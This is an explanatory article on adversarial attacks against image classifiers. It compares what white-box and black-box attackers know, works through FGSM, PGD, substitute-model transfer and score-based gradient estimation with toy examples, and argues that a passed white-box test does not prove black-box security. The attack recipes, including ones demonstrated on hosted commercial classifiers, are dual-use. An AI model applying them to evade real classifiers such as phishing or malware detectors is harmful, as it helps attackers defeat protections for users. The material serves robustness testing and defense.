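# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks: why security against one does not imply security against the other

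## What do white-box and black-box attackers each know?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these attacks most closely on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "washer". A taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards agency (NIST, 2025) dates work on fooling linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues found an effective way to fool neural networks.

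A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and its parameters (the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behaviour). A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters and works from the model's outputs, related data or another model. Many defences have stopped the standard white-box attacks but failed against black-box ones, even though black-box attackers know less about the model.

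### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The usual definition has two conditions. Take a natural input x, a changed version x′, and some measure D of the distance between them. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) put it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the model misclassifies x′.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make. Some authors also require the model to have classified the original x correctly. The definition assumes that a change within the budget never alters what the picture really shows, so a new label must be a mistake.

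For images, the most common distance is the ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, and a budget of 8/255 then lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight of the original steps. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which is a faint change. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses 8/255 as its fixed budget for CIFAR-10 (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

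In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier for everyday photographs. It correctly labelled 77.5% of 102 randomly chosen pictures before the attack, and 30.4% after a one-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most eight. The researchers also printed some of the altered pictures and viewed them through a classification app on a phone. The app recognised the clean print of a washer but mislabelled the altered prints, even though the researchers had made them using a different model from the one in the app.

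Small pixel changes are more a convenient test case than a realistic model of real-world crime. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, needs the file to still run and do its harm, but doesn't care whether it looks similar. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change setting is highly limited, but argue that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

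### Loss, logits and the input gradient

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

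The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did on an input whose true class is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is the one at 67% and 2.41 if it is the one at 9%.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss on fixed inputs. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input to raise the loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, shows how to do this. It contains one number for each pixel value, whose sign shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss, and whose size shows how fast the loss would change. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. The main practical advantage of having the parameters is that backpropagation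 requires them.

### Two white-box attacks: FGSM and PGD

The simplest way to spend the budget is in one go. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the parameters, y is the true label, and "sign" replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1, leaving zeros unchanged.

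Suppose a model classifies a three-pixel image, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), as either "cat" or "dog". The dog logit is always 0, and the cat logit is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, which is 0.4 for this image. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 60%. The image does show a cat, so the model is right, with a loss of 0.51.

The input gradient is about (−1.2, +0.8, −0.4). Its signs are (−, +, −), so the attacker lowers the first and third pixels by ε = 0.1 and raises the second by the same amount, giving x′ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). The cat logit falls to −0.2 and the probability of "cat" falls to 45%, so the model classifies the input as "dog". The loss rises to 0.80.

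Random noise of the same size would probably have failed. There are eight ways to move each of three pixels up or down by 0.1, and only one of them turns the cat into a dog (another produces an exact tie). With thousands of pixels, random noise is very unlikely to hit the right combination, but the gradient gives it immediately.

Real attacks also work with budgets far smaller than 0.1 because images have many inputs, and changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an FGSM step shifts the output by ε times m times n. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.1, the shift is less than 0.01 for three inputs and 9.6 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

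For a linear model like the toy one, a single step is the best possible attack. Neural networks bend, and the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. With step size α, it repeats

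xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π (the projection) pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. In the toy image with α = 0.04, the first pixel would go from 0.5 to 0.46, 0.42 and then 0.38, which is more than 0.1 from where it began, so the projection returns it to 0.40. Attackers commonly start PGD from a random point within the budget and run it several times, keeping the best result.

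The extra steps often make the attack stronger. Kurakin and colleagues tried a close relative of PGD on Inception v3 with a budget of four pixel steps, and it left 12.7% of pictures correctly labelled, compared with 33.3% for the one-step attack. (Each figure comes from its own sample of 102 pictures, so the gap is approximate.) Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so it is no evidence of security when a model's gradients have become useless, which researchers call gradient masking.

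### What a defender may reveal or keep secret

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they may do and what they know. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. The perturbation budget limits what the attacker may do. Without these details, a success rate means little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, makes the same point about attacks on those systems.

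Knowledge is where the vocabulary gets untidy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observed that earlier authors had used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different things, often giving one word several meanings. They declined to redefine the words yet again and listed what a defender might reveal:

- the architecture and the parameters;
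- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness the model uses when it runs, either the actual random values or only their distribution;
- if the parameters are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether it returns scores or only the top label.

Attackers may also know the design of the defence, and security researchers generally assume that they do. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep something like a key secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

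An attacker who sees scores can learn much more from a query than one who sees only labels. If the first pixel of the toy image is lowered by 0.1 and the others are left alone, the probability of "cat" drops from 60% to 52%. The attacker who sees scores learns that the change helped, while the one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by the capabilities they need. The table below adds the defence and its randomness to this scheme. A score-based attacker queries the target and uses its probabilities or logits. A decision-based attacker also queries the target but uses only the label. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target.

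| What the attacker uses | White-box | Score-based | Decision-based | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | yes | no | no | at most a rough idea |
| Parameters | yes | no | no | only the substitute's |
| Training data | not needed | no | no | often, in whole or part |
| Design of the defence | yes | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Randomness at run time | its distribution | no | no | no |
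| Scores from the target | can compute them | yes | no | sometimes |
| Labels from the target | can compute them | come with the scores | yes | sometimes |

The "sometimes" entries reflect two ways of getting a substitute. An attacker can train one on the original data and labels without querying the target, or can first query the target for labels, so that the substitute learns to copy the target.

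Other authors would define some of these columns differently. An attacker might download a model's parameters and run PGD without ever seeing the training data. Athalye and colleagues count this as a white-box attack because they require only knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the defence. NIST would call the same attacker gray-box because it includes the training data in white-box knowledge. NIST allows a black-box attacker query access but no other information about how the model was made, whereas Mahmood and colleagues allow one to have the entire training set. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, require only that a black-box attacker have incomplete information about the model's inner workings. For gradients, the important distinction is whether the attacker has the parameters. An attacker with the parameters and the architecture can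 compute the input gradient, while one without the parameters must estimate it, use another model's gradient or attack without one.

### Where each kind of access occurs

White-box access is common wherever developers publish their models' weights. The RobustBench library alone offers more than 80 defended image classifiers for download. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the frequent use of white-box testing in research to the habit of releasing models and defences.

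Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep its parameters on their own servers. Customers send inputs and receive predictions, which NIST notes may be labels or confidence scores, depending on the service. The output format therefore determines whether an attacker who buys access can mount a score-based attack or only a decision-based one. Attackers can also use queries to a commercial product to prepare a transfer attack. In one case NIST records, researchers trained a shadow model of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

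Secret parameters may not stay secret. An attacker can get the parameter file through theft, an employee's carelessness or a leak, and can then compute gradients exactly as the owner can. An attacker can also use model extraction, a slower method that recovers information about the architecture or the weights through queries. Trained parameters do poorly on the two tests for a legitimate secret, because replacing them means training again and queries can reveal some of them. So it seems unwise to rely on their secrecy for a model's security, even if they are secret today.

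Real attackers often don't use this mathematics. Researchers examined 4,600 samples on which a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) criticizes research, with some justification, for tending to treat each item of knowledge as either present or absent.

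### Robust accuracy

Researchers compare defences by their robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Nobody can try every perturbation of 3,072 numbers, and computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack then fools it on 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. The true figure can't be higher, because the 300 failures are real, but it can be much lower, because a better attack might fool the model on 200 more. Running attacks therefore gives only an upper limit, and a badly tuned attack makes the model look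 more robust than it is. Certification methods, which prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label, give a lower limit, often far below the true figure.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to try to tighten the upper limit on robust accuracy. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD, and a third also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, the Square Attack, is a black-box attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, none later than 2024. The most robust of them had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255. This means that it misclassified about a quarter of the test images, either before any attack or after one of the four. The figure doesn't show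 how many of the remaining images a fifth attack would cause it to misclassify.

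## Why is white-box security expected to cover black-box attacks, and where does the argument fail?

Security engineers like to test a system against an attacker who knows more than any real one is likely to. If the system withstands that attacker, they expect it to withstand attackers who know less. For a classifier, this means running attacks that use the model's parameters and assuming that the result also covers attackers who don't have them. That inference holds if the model is secure against every white-box attacker, but a robustness figure obtained by running attacks measures only how well the model withstood the attacks its testers ran, which isn't enough to support it.

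### Kerckhoffs' principle and the search for a key

The expectation that white-box security covers black-box attacks comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for designing military ciphers, one of which became known as Kerckhoffs' principle. In modern terms, the principle is that the security of a cryptosystem "must lie in the choice of its keys only" (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*), and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

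Tramèr and colleagues define a black-box attacker as someone who knows the target's architecture and training procedure, including any defence built into it, but not the target's parameters or the random numbers used in training. This attacker resembles Kerckhoffs' enemy, who has the machine but not the key, so a classifier's parameters seem to correspond to the key.

But parameters don't work well as a secret key, because queries can reveal some of them, as the previous section noted, and the attacker doesn't need an exact copy. Decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit usually produces gibberish, whereas adversarial examples made on a substitute model that only roughly agrees with the target can still fool the target. When Mahmood and colleagues trained a substitute on the defence's answers to queries instead of the original labels, the attack's success rate improved by 20% or more against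 seven of nine defences.

Replacing the parameters means training again, and Tramèr and colleagues used 50 machines at once to train their large photograph classifiers. Retraining might not help much, because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, whereas a new cipher key makes whatever an attacker learned about the old key worthless. A standard Inception v3 classifier mislabelled 22.0% of clean photographs and 43.8% of photographs that Tramèr and colleagues had altered to fool Inception v4, a network with a different architecture. If a company retrained its model after a leak, some of the thief's old adversarial examples would probably still work.

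Researchers have therefore tended to give the attacker the parameters as well. This is a stronger assumption than Kerckhoffs made, since nobody expects a cipher to stay secure once the attacker has its key. It is reasonable to expect a classifier to withstand an attacker who has its parameters, because classifying pictures correctly doesn't depend on a secret. If a model gives the right label everywhere within the perturbation budget, no attacker can find an adversarial example within that budget, however much the attacker knows.

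Tramèr and colleagues call white-box security the stronger notion and the one models should ideally achieve, but they consider black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models.

### The containment argument

The case for expecting white-box security to cover black-box attacks has three steps.

1. An attack is a procedure. It takes an input, together with whatever the attacker knows or can find out about the model, and produces a changed input within the budget.
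2. Attackers needn't use everything they know. Someone who has the parameters can put them aside and follow any black-box procedure. If the procedure calls for queries, the attacker can answer them by running a private copy of the model.
3. Every black-box attack is therefore also available to the white-box attacker, so the best white-box attack does at least as much damage as the best black-box attack.

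To write this as mathematics, let W be the set of all attacks that a white-box attacker could run, and B the set that a black-box attacker could run. Let acc(a) be the model's accuracy under attack a. Step 2 says that B is contained in W, and it follows that

min { acc(a) : a ∈ W } ≤ min { acc(a) : a ∈ B }

because adding members to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it.

In the toy cat-or-dog model from the previous section, a black-box attacker could find the adversarial example (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) by submitting all eight images made by moving each pixel up or down by 0.1. An attacker with the parameters can run the same search on a laptop without computing a gradient.

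Whether an adversarial example exists within the budget depends on the model and the input, not on what the attacker knows, so any image that fools the model when a black-box attacker submits it also fools it when a white-box attacker does. Knowledge only makes the search easier. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images. An attacker who could query them all would find every adversarial example without knowing any of the model's parameters. Real attackers can search only a tiny part of that space, and the gradient is normally the best guide to which part.

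### Conditions for containment

The argument assumes that the white-box and black-box attackers differ only in what they know about the model. If they differ in other ways, the black-box attacker may have attacks that the white-box attacker lacks.

The two attackers must have the same budget, measured in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues mention that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had evaded an adversarially trained model by transferring larger changes than the model had seen in training. That is a useful warning to anyone deploying such a model, but it doesn't show that a black-box attacker beat a white-box one with the same budget. Budgets in different units can also be hard to compare by eye. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence meant to resist changes with an ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance) of up to 1.5, and an attack that changes no pixel value by more than 0.1. Although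 0.1 looks smaller than 1.5, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, far above the defence's limit.

Both attackers must also have the same goal for the argument to hold. Making a classifier call a cat a "washer" (a targeted attack) is harder than making it call the cat anything but a cat (an untargeted attack). If testers compare a targeted white-box attack with an untargeted black-box one, the black-box attack may succeed more often because its task is easier.

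A white-box attacker may lack data that a black-box attacker has. Mahmood and colleagues' table of required capabilities lists training or test data for the two kinds of transfer attack they study, but not for white-box attacks. An attacker with only the capabilities listed for white-box attacks couldn't train a substitute model on the original data, as their transfer attackers do. If the rows are read as definitions of attackers, the white-box attacker doesn't have every capability of the transfer attackers, so the containment argument doesn't apply.

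This is a minor point, because the table lists what each attack needs, not everything the attacker is allowed to have. A white-box attacker without data could also make up inputs and label them with the private copy of the model. Mahmood and colleagues don't base their argument on the missing tick either. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the white-box attacker the architecture, the training algorithm, the training data, the random numbers used in training and the parameters. This attacker has or can reproduce everything their black-box attackers have.

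A white-box attacker usually doesn't need query access, because the parameters let them run the model privately as often as they like. The exception is when the live system includes something their copy lacks, such as a fixed secret step that the operator adds before the classifier. A black-box attacker who queries the live system sees the effects of that step, while a white-box attacker working only from the published parameters doesn't. To be able to do everything the black-box attacker can, the white-box attacker must also be able to query the live system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input are less of a problem, because an attacker who knows their distribution can simulate them.

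The argument also fails if the white-box attacker has too little computing time. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on image classifiers generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. If a tester stops the white-box attacker after 100 steps, the test doesn't cover many black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

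### What a test measures

Suppose that all these conditions hold. The inequality is then true, but it compares the best attack in W with the best attack in B, and nobody knows what either of them is. Testers run a short list of attacks, T, and report the lowest accuracy they see. Since T is only a part of W,

min { acc(a) : a ∈ W } ≤ min { acc(a) : a ∈ T }

which is why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, as the previous section explained.

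A black-box attack can then appear stronger than a white-box attack. In a hypothetical test, a model correctly classifies 100 clean images, 80 of which have an adversarial example within the attack budget, though the testers don't know this. PGD fools the model on 20 of the images, and a transfer attack with the same budget fools it on 40.

| Quantity | Accuracy | Do the testers know it? |
|---|---|---|
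| Under PGD | 80% | yes |
| Under the transfer attack | 60% | yes |
| Under whichever of the two works on each image | 55% | yes, if they compare image by image |
| True robust accuracy | 20% | no |

The containment argument requires the true figure to be no higher than 80% and no higher than 60%, and 20% satisfies both. It doesn't require PGD to be stronger than the transfer attack, because each is only one attack in W. The 80% figure correctly measures accuracy under one run of PGD, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that an attacker without the parameters can't push accuracy below 80%.

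The third row assumes that 15 images fell to both attacks, so 45 fell to at least one. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image in this way, as AutoAttack does. A white-box attacker could reduce accuracy to 55% by trying both attacks on the private copy and submitting whichever result works. Because white-box attackers can also use the transfer attack, its success on 40 images rules out a claim of 80% robust accuracy against them.

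Testing with more attacks helps only if the attacks differ. Carlini and colleagues point out that PGD differs from an older attack, the basic iterative method, mainly in its random starting point, so a model that resists one will probably resist the other. They also warn that strong published attacks may do badly against a new defence, because their designers tuned them on existing defences. Testers need to ask why the new defence might stop an attack and then design another that avoids that problem, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

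Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Surviving a list of attacks cannot show this, however long the list is. A mathematical certificate can show it for particular inputs and a stated budget, and the certificate then covers black-box attackers as well.

### Did the principle fail, or the test?

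Researchers agree that defences have stopped white-box attacks and then fallen to black-box ones. They disagree about how to describe it.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute to cryptology the principle that a defence shown to be secure against a white-box attacker is also secure against a black-box attacker, but write that in adversarial machine learning "this principle does NOT always hold true". They explain this by gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradient that white-box attacks use directly. Those attacks then fail, but attacks that don't use the gradient directly may still work.

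Athalye and colleagues describe the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one and conclude that white-box attacks should do better than black-box attacks. When they do worse, Athalye and colleagues take it as a sign that the defence is obfuscating its gradients and that the tester needs a better white-box attack.

A black-box attack can do better than a white-box attack if the white-box attack is weak, as Tramèr and colleagues found with an Inception v3 model. Alexey Kurakin and two co-authors had adversarially trained the model on one-step attacks. It resisted those attacks but remained vulnerable to white-box attacks with many steps. Since adversarial examples from multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models, Kurakin and his co-authors concluded that black-box attackers would have little success. When Tramèr and colleagues tried one-step attacks, the model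 mislabelled 26.6% of images if the attack was computed on the model itself, and 36.3% if it was transferred from an undefended Inception v4. They called the model's apparent robustness to one-step attacks misleading, because training had made its gradient less useful for computing attacks. But the model had never been secure against white-box attackers, since multi-step attacks already worked on it.

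Both descriptions can be right because "white-box" has two meanings here. Mahmood and colleagues use "white-box attacks" for the set G of methods, such as FGSM and PGD, that follow the target's own gradient. A transfer attack belongs to B but not to G, so B isn't contained in G, and the best attack in B may well be stronger than the best attack in G. Robustness to every attack in G therefore doesn't imply robustness to B. Athalye and colleagues use the term for W, which includes G, B and anything else that a fully informed attacker might think of, so robustness to every attack in W does imply robustness to B.

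Papers that propose defences have made the confusion worse, because they tend to call a defence "white-box secure" once it has survived a few attacks from G. Even Athalye and colleagues, in their paper's summary, describe the nine defences in their case study as "white-box-secure", though they go on to break six of them completely and a seventh in part. They can only mean that the defences' designers had claimed white-box security. If that is what the term means, Mahmood and colleagues are clearly right that white-box security doesn't guarantee black-box security, and that testing only against white-box attacks can produce "highly misleading claims about robustness".

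Still, it seems better to say, as Athalye and colleagues do, that the test failed than to say that the principle fails. Saying that the principle fails suggests that white-box and black-box security are separate properties, that a model could truly have the first and lack the second, and that a defence is safe once it has passed a test of each kind. In the invented example, the testers ran one attack of each kind and got 55%, when the true figure was 20%. Saying that the test failed gives them a reason to look for a stronger attack.

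Carlini and colleagues write that white-box evaluations imply robustness to black-box adversaries. Taken literally, that is too strong, since testing a model with attacks implies robustness only to those attacks. But the evaluation they recommend includes transfer attacks and attacks that don't use gradients, so in practice they don't rely on the inference.

Researchers still make this inference. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a system that looks for unusual events, such as accidents and fights, in surveillance video. They write that models that withstand white-box attacks "often maintain robustness against weaker black-box perturbations". They treat this as a hypothesis and test it with two score-based attacks, NES and Bandit. The table gives their results on three video collections as AUROC percentages. AUROC is the chance that the system rates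 a random abnormal frame as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| NES (black-box) | 84.2 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Bandit (black-box) | 83.5 | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps (white-box) | 77.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | 73.1 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| A³, an adaptive version of AutoAttack (white-box) | 73.6 | 71.5 | 73.6 |

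PGD did more damage than either black-box attack on all three datasets, as expected if the gradient is useful. But even 1,000 steps of PGD didn't find the worst case. On UCF-Crime, PGD left a score of 78.7 and A³ lowered it to 71.5, so using the PGD score as a floor for all weaker attackers would have set the floor at least seven points too high. The two black-box attacks are also less independent of PGD than they seem, because both estimate the gradient from the model's scores. Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks can also fail under some forms of gradient masking, for instance when a model thresholds its outputs. A transfer attack or a decision-based attack would have tested the hypothesis better.

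## How do black-box attacks work without the model's gradient?

An attacker who can't backpropagate through the target can instead use another model's gradient, measure how the target's scores change from query to query, or follow the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original image.

### Training a substitute by querying the target

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers hosted on companies' own servers, using only the labels the classifiers returned. Earlier transfer attacks had required a large labelled training set. This attack started with about a hundred images and used the target classifier to label the rest of the training set. Against a classifier of handwritten digits, the method works as follows.

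1. Collect a few suitable inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute. Any design that suits images will do.
3. Query the target for the label of each input.
4. Train the substitute on these inputs and labels.
5. Make a new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the collection, and go back to step 3.
6. After several rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and submit the results to the target.

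The choice of new inputs in step 5 matters. When the researchers tried querying the target with random noise, the substitute failed to learn. They used the substitute's Jacobian instead, which is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If F is the substitute and Õ(x) is the label that the target gave to x, the new input is

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)])

where J_F(x)[Õ(x)] is the row of the Jacobian for that label. With λ = 0.1, each pixel moves by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the substitute's score for the label. The substitute's output changes quickly along this path, so the target's label at the far end is a useful check on whether the two models agree there. The formula looks like FGSM, but its purpose is to pick informative queries.

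The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The researchers cut the number of queries to 2,000, with little loss of success, by extending only a random sample of the collection in later rounds.

Their first target was a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that revealed neither the architecture nor the parameters. The classifier labelled 94.97% of clean digits correctly. A substitute whose training started from 150 real test images labelled only 81.20% correctly, yet the target mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images made with that substitute. Another substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It labelled 67.00% of digits correctly, but the target mislabelled 78.72% of the adversarial images made with it.

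The researchers then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Using a simple linear substitute and 800 queries, they created adversarial examples that Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

These experiments showed that someone who sees only labels, and has none of the target's training data, can obtain a usable gradient, but the results are now mostly of historical interest. Small grey digits are an easy test case, and the budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was nearly ten times the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for colour photographs. Between 5% and 8% of the digits would have been misread without any attack. Amazon's model was also linear, a type that is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

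Copying a classifier of colour photographs takes more queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allowed 150,000 queries for a transfer attack on CIFAR-10 without access to the training data, and the whole attack took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. An attacker who already has a similar model can skip the copying. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) points out that the attacker then doesn't need to interact with the target before sending the adversarial image.

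### Why adversarial examples transfer, and when they don't

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so two models that agree on the signs produce the same adversarial image, even if they differ in other ways. The toy classifier from the first section computes its cat logit as 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1.5. Suppose an attacker targets it using a substitute with weights of 1, −4 and 2. These are poor estimates, but their signs are right, so FGSM on the substitute gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), which the target classifies as "dog". If the substitute had the wrong sign for the second pixel, FGSM would give (0.4, 0.1, 0.7), which the target would still classify as "cat".

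With thousands of pixels, the substitute's signs needn't all match the target's. If the target is linear, the attack's effect is proportional to the total absolute weight of the pixels with the right sign minus that of the pixels with the wrong sign. A substitute that is right about three quarters of the weight has half the effect of a white-box attack, which may be enough.

Papernot and colleagues checked whether real models agree in this way by comparing the gradient signs of their substitutes and a target on 10,000 digits. The chi-square statistic, which grows as two sets of data depart from independence, was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes and the target. Agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and increased as the substitute trained. They offered this as an intuition for why examples transfer and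 left a formal treatment to later work.

They also reported that the substitute's architecture had a limited effect on transfer, but the effect appears larger in their results, at least for some budgets. At a budget of 0.4, the transfer rate was 75.74% for a substitute with the same architecture as the target, but only 43% to 54% for substitutes without convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns.

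Later work has found that transfer depends heavily on which substitute is paired with which target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) linked transfer to whether the two detectors share a basic network, pretraining or training data, and found that the importance of each varies by attack. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested models that read marks on ballots and reported a transfer rate of 0.6% for one pair. Such a low rate is weak evidence that the target is robust, because attacks built on another substitute might have transferred much better.

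Attackers can make transfer more likely by choosing their substitutes carefully. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained models make better substitutes than ordinary ones. Changes computed on an ordinary model tend to exploit details peculiar to it, so they transfer well mainly to closely related models, such as a larger version of the same network. Attackers can also compute one change that fools several substitutes at once, or use smoother substitutes, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists as a known aid to transfer. Targeted attacks are harder in general and also transfer less reliably.

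### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient by querying the model. Let f be the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The model is wrong once f falls below zero. The obvious method is to change one pixel value slightly, query the model, record how much f changes, and repeat for every other value. Estimating one gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 values. A 100-step PGD attack needs a gradient at every step, so it would take more than 300,000 queries.

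It is usually cheaper to change all the pixels at once in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the estimator that many attacks use:

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number μ scales the step along each uᵢ, and m is the number of directions tried. If moving along uᵢ raises f, the estimate shifts towards uᵢ, and if it lowers f, the estimate shifts away. For a small μ, the fraction is close to the slope of f along uᵢ. When the attacker multiplies each slope by its direction and averages the results over many directions, the contributions of unrelated pixels cancel and the gradient remains. An inaccurate estimate is enough if it gives the attacker a direction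 that lowers f, so m can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a variant called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. Every entry of the random direction v is either +1 or −1, and the attacker queries on both sides of the current image:

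gᵢ = [(f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)) / 2δ] · vᵢ

The attacker averages the gᵢ, takes a step that lowers f, projects the image back into the budget and repeats.

In the toy model, the attacker can recover f by dividing the "cat" probability by the "dog" probability and taking the logarithm. The original image is x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), and the table uses δ = 0.01.

| Direction v | "Cat" at x + δv | "Cat" at x − δv | Slope of f along v | Slope × v |
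|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 60.35% | 59.39% | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 61.30% | 58.42% | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 59.87% | 59.87% | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, +1, +1) | 58.90% | 60.83% | −4 | (4, −4, −4) |

The average of the last column is (3, −2, 1), which equals the model's weights. The first two rows alone average (4, −2, 4), which has the right signs, though not the right sizes. The signs are enough for the attacker to lower the first and third pixels, raise the second and obtain the same adversarial image as FGSM after four queries. Nudging the three pixels one at a time would also have taken four queries, but the method uses fewer queries than nudging when images have thousands of pixels.

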